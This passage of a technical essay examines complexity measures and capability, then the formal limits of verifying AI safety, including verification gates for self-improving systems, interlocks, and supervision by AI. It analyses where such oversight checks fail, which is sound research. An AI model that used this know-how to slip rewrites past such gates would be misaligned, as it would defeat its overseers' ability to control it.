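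Epiplexity would probably separate the two training runs. An observer trying to predict each game's result from its positions could learn a lot from the real run, such as the value of the pieces and the danger of an exposed king. In the scrambled run the results are pseudorandom, so an observer without the seed would find only time-bounded entropy. The area under the observer's loss curve should therefore be large for the real run and close to zero for the scrambled one. This too is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AlphaZero's games.

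But epiplexity measures structure of any kind, whether or not it helps with the task. If the reward were reversed, the program would learn to lose as quickly as it could. Its opponent would be trying to lose too, so the program would have to find ways to force the opponent to win. The games would be full of regularities, and epiplexity might be as high as in ordinary training, even though the resulting network would be hopeless at ordinary chess.

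Grasp, the performance a system reaches at each work budget, does rise as AlphaZero improves. Silver and colleagues in effect measured it when they plotted playing strength against thinking time. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. An untrained network with the same time per move would have played far worse. For the reversed run, grasp would be high if the task were to lose and low if it were to win, as it should be.

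Grasp rises with capability because its definition includes performance. It therefore cannot be calculated from the file of weights alone, and its rise is not independent evidence that a more capable system must be more complex. A rise in chess strength also does not show that each version was better at producing the next, which Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires.

### Systems that take in data

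Most AI systems that improve themselves are not closed. Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most advanced self-improving language-model systems still depend on outside tests. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can rewrite its own code but relies on external benchmarks to judge the changes. For such a system, the bound needs one more term. If d is everything that has come in from outside, then

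K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + |d| + log₂ n + small terms

Even with this extra term, the growth may be modest. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 changes to itself and receives only a pass or fail for each. These verdicts can add at most 10,000 bits to its complexity, about as much as 200 words of plain text, however much they help it improve.

Some knowledge can only come from outside a system. Self-play could not have taught AlphaZero who the world chess champion was. When a system learns such a fact, K rises for a good reason, but the size of the rise is a poor measure of the information's value. A program that had been learning to lose would need only one bit from outside, a signal to reverse its reward, to start learning to win. Saving the results of a billion coin flips would raise its K by about a billion bits without changing how it plays.

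True randomness has the same effect. Suppose AlphaZero's starting weights had come from a physical source of random bits instead of a generator with a stored seed. The network's K would then have been hundreds of millions of bits before the first game, when it was playing at random. Training could have lowered K by replacing random weights with ones determined by the rules of chess, so K might have fallen while AlphaZero was learning to beat Stockfish.

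## Does the measure ignore noise and memorised data?

Plain Kolmogorov complexity counts every random detail a network has stored, while sophistication and epiplexity are meant to leave such details out. Several groups have now estimated complexity in trained networks, which gives some evidence of how well this works.

### Networks trained on random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so a string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured how many fewer bits were needed to describe the training data with the trained network than without it.

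The networks memorised small data sets completely. With larger ones, the total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). One network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

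The experiment also gives a rare lower limit on a network's K. If the strings came from real coin flips, they almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The network shortens their description by 25 million bits, so its own K must be at least about 25 million bits. Yet it can't predict a new string any better than chance. Its sophistication would almost certainly be low, because a short program that trains a network on coin flips typically produces networks like it. (If the strings came from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed, even K would be low.)

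Real text mixes memorised details with general patterns. To separate them, Morris and colleagues compare the network m with a reference model r, usually a larger network trained on much more text. The amount of a passage x that m has memorised is

K(x|r) − K(x|r, m)

The estimates of both terms come from the probabilities that the two networks, m and r, give to the passage. If m correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" and r predicts the answer equally well, the measure counts none of the answer as memorised.

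As the researchers trained a network of fixed size on more text, the amount it memorised by this measure rose and then fell. Its predictions of new text began to improve at about the point where the data exceeded the network's capacity. With the largest data sets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, networks completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so those completions came from general patterns.

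What counts as general depends on the reference model. If both networks have stored the same famous poem, the measure does not count the poem as memorised. Gell-Mann's example of a stained necktie has the same problem.

### Noise and structure from similar programs

Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on cellular automata whose rules set each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. They trained language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. The programs that generate the data are almost identical for different rules and do the same amount of computation, but the results differed greatly between rules.

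| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Falls slowly throughout training | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces a predictable, repeating pattern. The output of Rule 30 is effectively noise to the networks, even though a simple program generates all of it. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can gradually learn how they behave. The estimate of epiplexity therefore ignored noise in this test, including noise that K would count as simple.

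Noise can still raise epiplexity indirectly. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for only four steps and hid up to five of the 32 starting cells from the network. Each hidden cell added one random bit that the network could not predict. It also raised epiplexity, because the network had to learn to infer the hidden values from the part of the answer it had already seen.

Epiplexity can also fall when the observer improves. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict Rule 54 over 64 steps by writing out every fourth intermediate row. At low compute budgets, these networks did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain budget, they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so they didn't need a long list of patterns and collisions.

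### The same chess games in two orders

A network usually learns more from a larger data set, so comparisons between data sets of different sizes are hard to interpret. Finzi and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the same chess games in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the network had to learn how a game might have reached it.

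With a large enough compute budget, the version with the position first had higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy. At small budgets, neither measure differed between the versions. K would be nearly the same for both versions, because a short program can convert one into the other.

The researchers then took a 10-million-parameter network trained on each version and trained it further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. Finzi and colleagues regard this as evidence that training on data with higher epiplexity can give a network skills that transfer to new tasks, though they stress that it does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

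Familiarity with the layout of the tasks could also explain some or all of the difference. The judging task presented a position followed by the answer, the order one network was trained on. The other network's training data showed positions only at the end of a game, with no moves left to predict. The puzzles presented a series of moves. A better test would compare more than two orders, on tasks whose layout favoured none of them.

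### Text, images and the amount of data

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues likewise found much more learnable structure in text than in images.

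Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks trained on text can be useful for tasks as different as controlling robots and proving theorems, while training on images has not brought such broad benefits. The ranking fits that explanation, but it covers only three sources of data, and the experiment did not test how well the networks transferred to other tasks.

The estimate also depends on how the data are encoded and how much there is. For an observer with unlimited computing for training, Finzi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the epiplexity of D tokens:

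S ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

The constants β and D₀ describe how quickly a network's loss falls as it trains on more data. With the published values, a trillion tokens of text have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits. The figure is about 5 billion bits for images of 32 × 32 pixels, and about 14 billion if a program first converts such images into tokens that describe larger features.

For text, β is 0.285, so ten times as much text has about five times the epiplexity. A network trained on ten times as much text is usually also more capable. If a study of data sets of different sizes found that epiplexity rose with capability, the amount of data might explain both.

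Finzi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of data, 125 billion tokens. One method sampled the text evenly, and the other favoured whichever parts were currently reducing the loss fastest. The second method gave higher estimated epiplexity and better average results on seven tests. This is better evidence, but it is only one comparison, and the second method selects text by something very close to what the estimator measures.

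### When the estimate counts memorised data

The simpler estimator of epiplexity adds up how far a network's loss is above its final level at each step of training. In most of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues showed the network each example only once. The network had to predict each example before it could memorise it, so its loss on random data never fell. Repeating the data changes what the estimate measures.

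Suppose a network trains on 50,000 pictures, each with a random label from a list of ten, until it has memorised every label. When the network first sees each label, it can only guess, so its loss is about 3.3 bits. By the end of training, its loss on the same labels is close to zero. The estimate is therefore at least 166,000 bits, all of which are memorised noise.

Yang and colleagues study the same quantity in networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. On the standard labelled image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it rose with the gap between a network's results on its training images and on new ones, with a correlation above 0.9. In their experiments, a high value predicts worse results on new images, whereas Finzi and colleagues interpret a high value as useful structure. To tell which interpretation is right, one also has to know whether the network saw the same data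 repeatedly and how well it does on new cases.

Language models are trained on most passages only once or a few times, but a standard software licence may appear on thousands of websites. A model can memorise the licence's wording, and the resulting fall in loss would count towards the estimate of epiplexity.

Qiu and colleagues' more rigorous code describes language models in about one bit per parameter when developers choose the model's size and the amount of training data to make the best use of their computing. That is well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found a network could store. The figures come from different networks, but the true gap may be wider, because Qiu and colleagues' figure is an upper limit and Morris and colleagues' is a lower limit. Common methods that compress the weights directly need up to four bits per parameter, whatever the network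 has learned. The length of the shorter code still does not show how much of its content is memorised, and Qiu and colleagues use the code to predict that repeating training data makes networks gradually overfit, or fit accidents in that data.

### Grokking: simpler networks that do better

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". It is a good test of a complexity measure because the network's size and training data stay the same throughout.

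DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic in which every answer is a remainder after division by 113. For multiplication, the networks saw 20% of the 12,769 possible problems. A table of the answers they saw would take about 17,000 bits, while a program that multiplies and takes the remainder is very short.

Compressing the weights with an ordinary program revealed almost nothing, because random detail left over from the start of training dominated the file. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified the weights first, by rounding the numbers and replacing tables of weights with simpler approximations. They then kept the smallest compressed file whose loss stayed within a fixed distance of the original network's. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from ordinary compression.

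The estimated complexity rose while the networks memorised. It fell as they began to solve new problems, whereas the common claim would predict a rise. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties and other methods that discourage complicated weights) stayed complex and never learned to solve new problems. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, had reported a similar fall in the number of different linear calculations that a network performs. In their networks, the loss on new cases fell linearly as this number fell.

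The coffee automaton left open what to blur in a neural network, and DeMoss and colleagues answer this by removing whatever the loss does not depend on. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025) argues that every measure separating regularity from randomness needs a choice of what to blur. For a safety team, DeMoss and colleagues' choice has the same drawback as epiplexity. Rare but dangerous behaviour hardly affects the average loss, so the simplified copy of the network may not contain it.

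Part of the measured fall in their main result may come from one of their penalties, which pushes the network towards the kind of simple weight tables that their compression method handles well. The experiments also used very small networks and tasks with a short exact rule. Much of what a language model needs to know, such as the names of rivers, has no such rule.

Morris and colleagues suggest that networks begin to generalise when they run out of room to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained networks on division with remainders, and some small networks with ample room to memorise the training data learned the rule without delay.

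Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the data and finding the rule. In their fitted formula, a network needs about 37 passes to memorise random data that would fill a tenth of its capacity, but more than 3,000 if the data would fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data sooner, and grokking appears when a network memorises the data before it finds the rule. The network size at which both take equally long roughly predicts where grokking begins, although the prediction is consistently off in one direction.

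They also measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, about a fifth of Morris and colleagues' figure, though for different networks and a different task. Capacity per parameter is therefore not fixed, and a network's spare capacity is a poor guide to what it has stored.

### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found the strongest reported link between compression and capability. It compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks and measured how compactly each could encode text. In every area tested, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.95.

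This result measures how well a model predicts data, not how complex the model is. In the two-part code, it corresponds to the bits needed to encode the data given the model's predictions, so a model with a very long description could still do well. Random details in the text matter little, because they add about the same number of bits for every model. Memorised text matters more, because a model that had stored the test passages would compress them extremely well.

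Model size and the amount of training data are obvious confounders. Training a larger model on more text usually improves both its compression and its benchmark scores. If that explains the correlation between the two, the correlation would still be useful for predicting scores, but it would not show that better compression causes greater capability.

The straight line is also hard to interpret. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are. One extra point might represent a tiny or an enormous improvement. If so, stretching part of the scale could turn the line into a curve without changing the ranking.

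### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the working time of skilled humans. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or rising eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would probably take people far longer.

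The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the human times are averages of only the successful attempts. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours might be from about 4 to 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it could be wrong if METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

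The horizon also covers only some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Noise has little effect on the time horizon because it measures capability. Adding a million random bits to a model's file, for example, leaves the time horizon unchanged. Memorised data is a greater problem, because a model that has stored the solution to a 20-hour task gets the same score as one that works it out. Testing on new tasks reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it if those tasks closely resemble old ones.

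Logical depth and the time horizon are both measured in time, but depth measures the computing needed to produce an object, while the horizon measures how long people need for tasks that the system can do. The horizon includes neither the system's history nor the computing it uses. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million single-digit multiplications, or about 278 hours at one per second. A program a few lines long, which has little logical depth, can do it almost instantly.

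Someone with a computer could also do the multiplication in a minute, so the human time depends on tools and training. This makes the horizon closer to Sunehag's measure of the work a task requires from a given starting state, with a skilled person doing the work. A recorded time is still only an upper limit on the least work needed.

A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that AI systems can do more of people's work, but not that their weights are becoming deeper. It isn't evidence against greater depth either, since systems with longer horizons may also contain the results of more computation. To find out whether depth rises with horizon, researchers would need to estimate depth for a series of models with known horizons, but they have no practical way to establish lower limits on the depth of trained weights. Measuring grasp would be easier. METR could compare models at several fixed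 computing budgets, with the same outside help, and report the longest tasks they complete at each budget.

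## Does high complexity block verification?

Hasan's theorem of April 2026 is the most direct attempt to prove that complexity puts safe behaviour beyond verification. It concerns single interactions, not whole systems. Hasan writes each interaction as one string,

x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩

where z is the input (such as a car's sensor readings), y is the system's output (such as a command to brake), and Π is the policy (such as a minimum stopping distance). P(x) is the statement that y satisfies Π on input z. To verify x is to prove P(x) in a fixed sound formal system F.

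### What Hasan proves

Hasan first assumes that compliant behaviour is varied, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) strings of m bits comply with the policy. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string has a complexity of m − d or more. For example, if one in every 2²⁰ strings of a million bits complies, some compliant string has a complexity of at least 999,980 bits.

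The theorem is that, for every large enough n, F proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof adapts Chaitin's by adding the policy. If F proved such a statement, a program much shorter than n bits could find the proof and print x, so K(x) could not be above n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify all the compliant cases above any given complexity. He infers that some safe decisions by autonomous vehicles contain too much information for any fixed verifier to certify.

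### What remains provable

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. A formal system that could prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" could also prove K(x) > n by itself, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out for any policy x. A verifier only has to prove P(x), and the theorem does not prevent that.

A policy that permits everything meets Hasan's assumption with d = 0. F can prove in one line that every string complies, whatever its complexity. F still cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for large n, so the theorem is true of this policy but the conclusion is false.

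A stopping-distance policy is a more realistic example. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at v = 20 and a = 5. Suppose the policy requires the recorded gap to the next car to be longer than this distance. The sensor readings may include millions of bits of camera noise, so K(x) may be in the millions. But a checker can verify x by reading the speed and the gap and doing one short calculation. Written out step by step, the calculation is a proof that x complies. The same is true of any policy that a program can decide, because the record of the program's run is a proof.

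Hasan's conclusion is true for some policies. A program can list everything that F proves, so if F could prove P(x) for every compliant x above some complexity, a program could list all those cases. It could also store the finitely many remaining compliant cases, and so list every compliant case. Conversely, if some program can list all the compliant cases, each one appears after finitely many steps, and the record of those steps is a proof. The conclusion therefore holds exactly when no program can list the compliant cases, a condition that doesn't depend on complexity. One policy that meets this condition is "y is a program that never halts".

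Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof π to each case, giving ⟨z, y, Π, π⟩, so that the verifier only has to check π. He recommends succinct proofs, cryptographic proofs that can be used to quickly confirm the result of a long computation. Different suppliers of a vehicle's perception software could attach such proofs to the data they share.

Attaching proofs is sensible engineering, but it does not overcome incompleteness. If a compliant case had no proof in F, nobody could attach one. If it has a proof, a fixed verifier with unlimited time would find it by checking all proofs in order. An attached proof saves the verifier that search, so it addresses a shortage of computing power, which Hasan says is not the source of his limit.

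### When complexity does block proof

Chaitin's argument does apply to some properties, and one can say which. Let Q be a property whose shortest description takes q bits, and let a be the length of the code that searches F's proofs. Suppose that everything with the property is more complex than the search program:

Q(x) implies K(x) > q + a

Then F cannot prove that any particular object has the property. If it could, a program of q + a bits would find the first such proof and print the object, which would be too simple to have the property.

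Q is "K(x) > n" in Chaitin's theorem and the ability to learn every sequence of complexity up to n in Legg's theorem. Both properties take only about log n bits to state but imply a complexity of about n or more, so they meet the condition once n is large. Hasan's combined statement also meets it, but only because it includes K(x) > n.

Ordinary safety properties do not meet the condition, because very simple objects have them. For example, a controller that keeps every valve shut never opens two at once, and a system that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice.

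More generally, no property that a program can decide meets the condition, unless nothing has the property. A short program could test all strings in order and print the first one that has the property, so at least one object with the property is hardly more complex than the property's description. This is true even of a demanding specification, such as reproducing a billion stored coin flips, because the specification has to contain the flips.

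A requirement can also combine a safety property with a capability that is too general to certify. If a system must learn every sequence up to a high complexity and never open two valves at once, nobody can prove that it meets the whole requirement, but its designers may still be able to prove the part about the valves.

### Small programs that set theory cannot settle

Low complexity does not guarantee that verification is possible. For example, a short program can go through all the proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would amount to a proof of ZF's consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that ZF can therefore settle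 only finitely many values of the busy beaver function.

Researchers have competed to make such programs as small as possible. They measure size by the number of states in a Turing machine, which reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape by following a table with two rules for each state. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, their argument relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Others had reduced the number to 432 by August 2025. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, and researchers used AI models for the last three improvements. Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine has 215 states, and a computer has checked the proof that it works.

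A table for 215 states has 430 rules. Each rule specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of 216 next states, counting "halt", so it has 864 possible forms and takes about 9.8 bits. The whole machine takes about 4,200 bits, about as much as 525 characters of text. The estimated file size of AlphaZero's chess network is about 190,000 times larger.

A computer-checked proof has settled the busy beaver problem for five states, so the smallest such machine has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20, which would take only about 256 bits to describe.

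To turn this into a safety problem, suppose a controller keeps all its valves shut while it runs the 215-state machine, and opens two of them at once if the machine ever halts. The controller's complexity is a few thousand bits plus a constant. If ZF is consistent, the controller never opens two valves at once, but ZF cannot prove this, even though the designers understand the program completely.

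The result depends on the choice of axioms. If we add an axiom stating that ZF is consistent, the proof takes a few lines. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a machine with only 192 states that halts if and only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, so this machine does not break the record for ZF.

High complexity doesn't always prevent verification either. Suppose a neural network with billions of weights sends commands to the valves through an interlock, a few lines of code that let a valve open only when all the others are shut. The proof that two valves never open at once depends only on the interlock and the valves, so it would be just as short if the network's weights were random. High K is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be unverifiable.

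### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) is the result people cite most often to argue that nobody can verify AI systems in general. It covers semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

The valve controller shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a controller will ever open two valves at once. For any program p, we could write a controller that keeps the valves shut while it runs p and opens two at once if p halts. We could then use the checker's output to determine whether p halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

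In this argument, K limits the checker. A checker that was right about every controller of up to n bits could also decide whether each program of up to about n bits halts, and any program that can do that must itself have a complexity of about n. So no small checker can be right about every large program. A small checker can still be right about many of them, and the limit does not show that any particular program is unverifiable.

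In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and shows that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next rewrite. He concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. In his view, a supervising AI would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although the worst cases take an impractical amount of computing.

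His theorem concerns a procedure that must give the right verdict on every possible rewrite. Designers can do without one by rejecting every rewrite that comes without a proof, or by putting the interlock where no rewrite can reach it. In the second case, the original proof still holds as the rest of the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures of this kind, called proof-carrying code and shielding, and regards them as unavoidable sacrifices. Requiring proofs does mean rejecting some safe rewrites, but Rice's theorem gives no estimate of how many, or of how much they would matter.

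### Gates that judge by a few features

A gate that learns to recognise safe changes faces a different limit, which has nothing to do with K. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to its own parameters. At step n, it accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens asks for both

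Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps the total risk finite and leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The second requires the gate to keep accepting improvements forever.

A classifier gate reduces each proposed change to a few measured features and bases its decision on those. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that unsafe changes can also appear wherever safe ones do. A standard inequality then ties the two probabilities together:

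TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. The gate can only reduce its risk by also rejecting more safe changes.

Suppose the gate uses one normally distributed feature, on which safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, and limits its risk at step n to 0.01/n². With β = 3/4, C is about 4.5, and the true positive rate is at most about 0.14/n^1.5. Over infinitely many steps, these bounds add up to about 0.37, so the gate would accept fewer than one change on average even if every proposed change were safe.

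The theorem covers risk limits that fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens notes that a classifier might meet both conditions if its risk fell more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/(n ln² n). It would still accept very few changes in practice. With the same feature, a million steps and a total risk of 1, the best classifier would accept about 87 changes if every proposal were safe. A verifier that could prove half of the proposals safe would accept about 500,000.

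A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that classifier gates failed in all 18 configurations tested. No experiment can run for infinitely many steps, so the result supports the general pattern more than the theorem.

The main theorem also assumes that parameters vary continuously and that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same over time, but the crucial assumption is that safe and unsafe proposals overlap. In Scrivens's setup, each setting of the parameters is either safe or unsafe, so the overlap exists only in the features the gate examines. The limit therefore comes from the information those features leave out.

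A gate that uses all the parameters can avoid this problem. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and the path moves by at most 4 metres per unit of parameter change. Then any change smaller than 0.5 moves the path by less than 2 metres, so the gate can safely accept it.

Scrivens tried this method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. Its guarantee that it would accept no unsafe changes depended on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes. Scrivens could avoid using estimates only for versions with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters. The method also accepts only small changes, so a system that kept improving would need a new safety margin each time it moved beyond the old one.

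### A trusted system that has to abstain

AI systems may also do the verifying themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted, and capable of human-level reasoning at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

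In the simplest version, the system A always answers, and its answer to a given question never changes. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G halts. G then runs forever if A answers yes and halts at once if A gives any other answer.

An accurate A cannot answer yes, because answering yes would make the answer false, so G halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G halts, while A must abstain or give a false answer. A longer version of the argument covers systems that use chance or sometimes fail to halt. Another covers properties such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A itself always halts and never enters such a state.

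G is only a few lines longer than the program for A, so the result does not depend on G being complex. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because there is another such program that the new system cannot judge. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems.

The definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, because a system that leaves even one problem unsolved fails it. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a program halts unless Alice says that it does. Alice can never truthfully say that it halts, although her colleagues can. The difficulty comes from making the program's behavior depend on the answers of whoever judges it.

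The theorem also limits what A can verify about other programs, not what people can verify about A. The argument works even if people trust A because they have proved it accurate. In an earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan used "safe" for what they now call accurate. Readers who don't know the paper's definitions could take that title to mean that a general AI system cannot be both harmless and trusted, which Panigrahy and Sharan did not prove.

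### The length of the shortest proof

Real computers have limited memory, so a program can in principle answer any question about which states they will reach. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. A program can search all the states the machine could enter for unsafe ones, and the record of that search is a proof. Such a proof would exist even for the controller that runs the 215-state machine, if the controller ran on a real computer and kept its valves shut once its memory was full. But even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so the main obstacle to verifying a fixed AI system on real hardware is that the proof may be too long.

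This makes the length of the shortest proof a more relevant quantity than K. For a statement φ and a formal system F, it is

L_F(φ) = min { |π| : π is a proof of φ in F }

and it is infinite if no proof exists.

The length of a proof depends on the property being proved as well as the system. AlphaZero's search chooses from a list of legal moves, so a proof that it makes only legal moves doesn't need to involve the network's weights. If the search is deterministic, a finite check could in principle settle whether AlphaZero can ever lose a game as White. But the obvious proof would have to cover every line of play open to its opponents, and nobody knows a short one.

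A short program can also need an extremely long proof that it halts. If a program halts, F can prove it by tracing the run. But no computable function of program length bounds the length of the shortest such proof, for the same reason that none bounds the busy beaver function.

Changing the reference machine alters K by at most a constant, but proof length has no such guarantee, because one new axiom can shorten a proof enormously. For any number of steps t, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within t steps. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this with an argument whose size does not depend on t, while A itself has to run for nearly t steps before it can give the answer. Designers who have good reason to trust one component can therefore make proofs elsewhere much shorter, though the result is then only as reliable as that component.

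Each new version of a self-improving system needs proof only for what earlier proofs don't cover. It may need no new proof if the system has an interlock it cannot rewrite, or an entirely new proof if the system has been completely rewritten. The change in the system's Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't determine how much new proof is needed.

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it. Checking time is roughly proportional to the proof's length, while a blind search for a proof of m bits may have to try 2ᵐ strings. Computers can also check proofs that are much too long for people to read. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checking programs have accepted it, although nobody can explain why it works.

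### How understanding shortens a proof

There is some evidence that understanding a neural network makes proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes experiments on small networks that pick out the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, helped the researchers prove with less computation that a network's accuracy was at least a certain value.

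The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. If someone has worked out that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check the two steps separately. Comparing pairs of numbers may be enough to show, for instance, that a larger number always attracts more attention than a smaller one, and there are only 64², or 4,096, pairs. A longer list would make the first proof much longer but would hardly change the number of pairs.

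The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding made proofs more compact. The proofs also tested the explanations. If an explanation leaves out something the network relies on, the accuracy a proof can guarantee tends to fall well below the network's actual accuracy.

The networks had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Even so, the researchers could not much shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into an output. It is not yet clear whether the approach would work for a large model, or for a property that is harder to define than picking the largest number.

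The main obstacle was the accumulation of small, unstructured errors. A network's weights match any neat explanation only approximately, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of the deviations. If 1,000 deviations can each shift the result by up to 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a total shift of 10, although random directions would typically produce a total of only about 0.3. A proof that ignores the details of the deviations has to allow for the full 10, which may be too much to guarantee anything useful. Including those details makes the proof longer.

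Random detail in the weights can therefore make verification harder even when it barely affects what the network does. Sophistication doesn't count this detail because there is nothing in it to learn, so a network with low sophistication could still need a very long proof. To avoid the problem, the researchers suggest arguing from typical errors instead of the worst case. That would allow shorter arguments about larger networks, but they would give a well-supported estimate instead of a proof.
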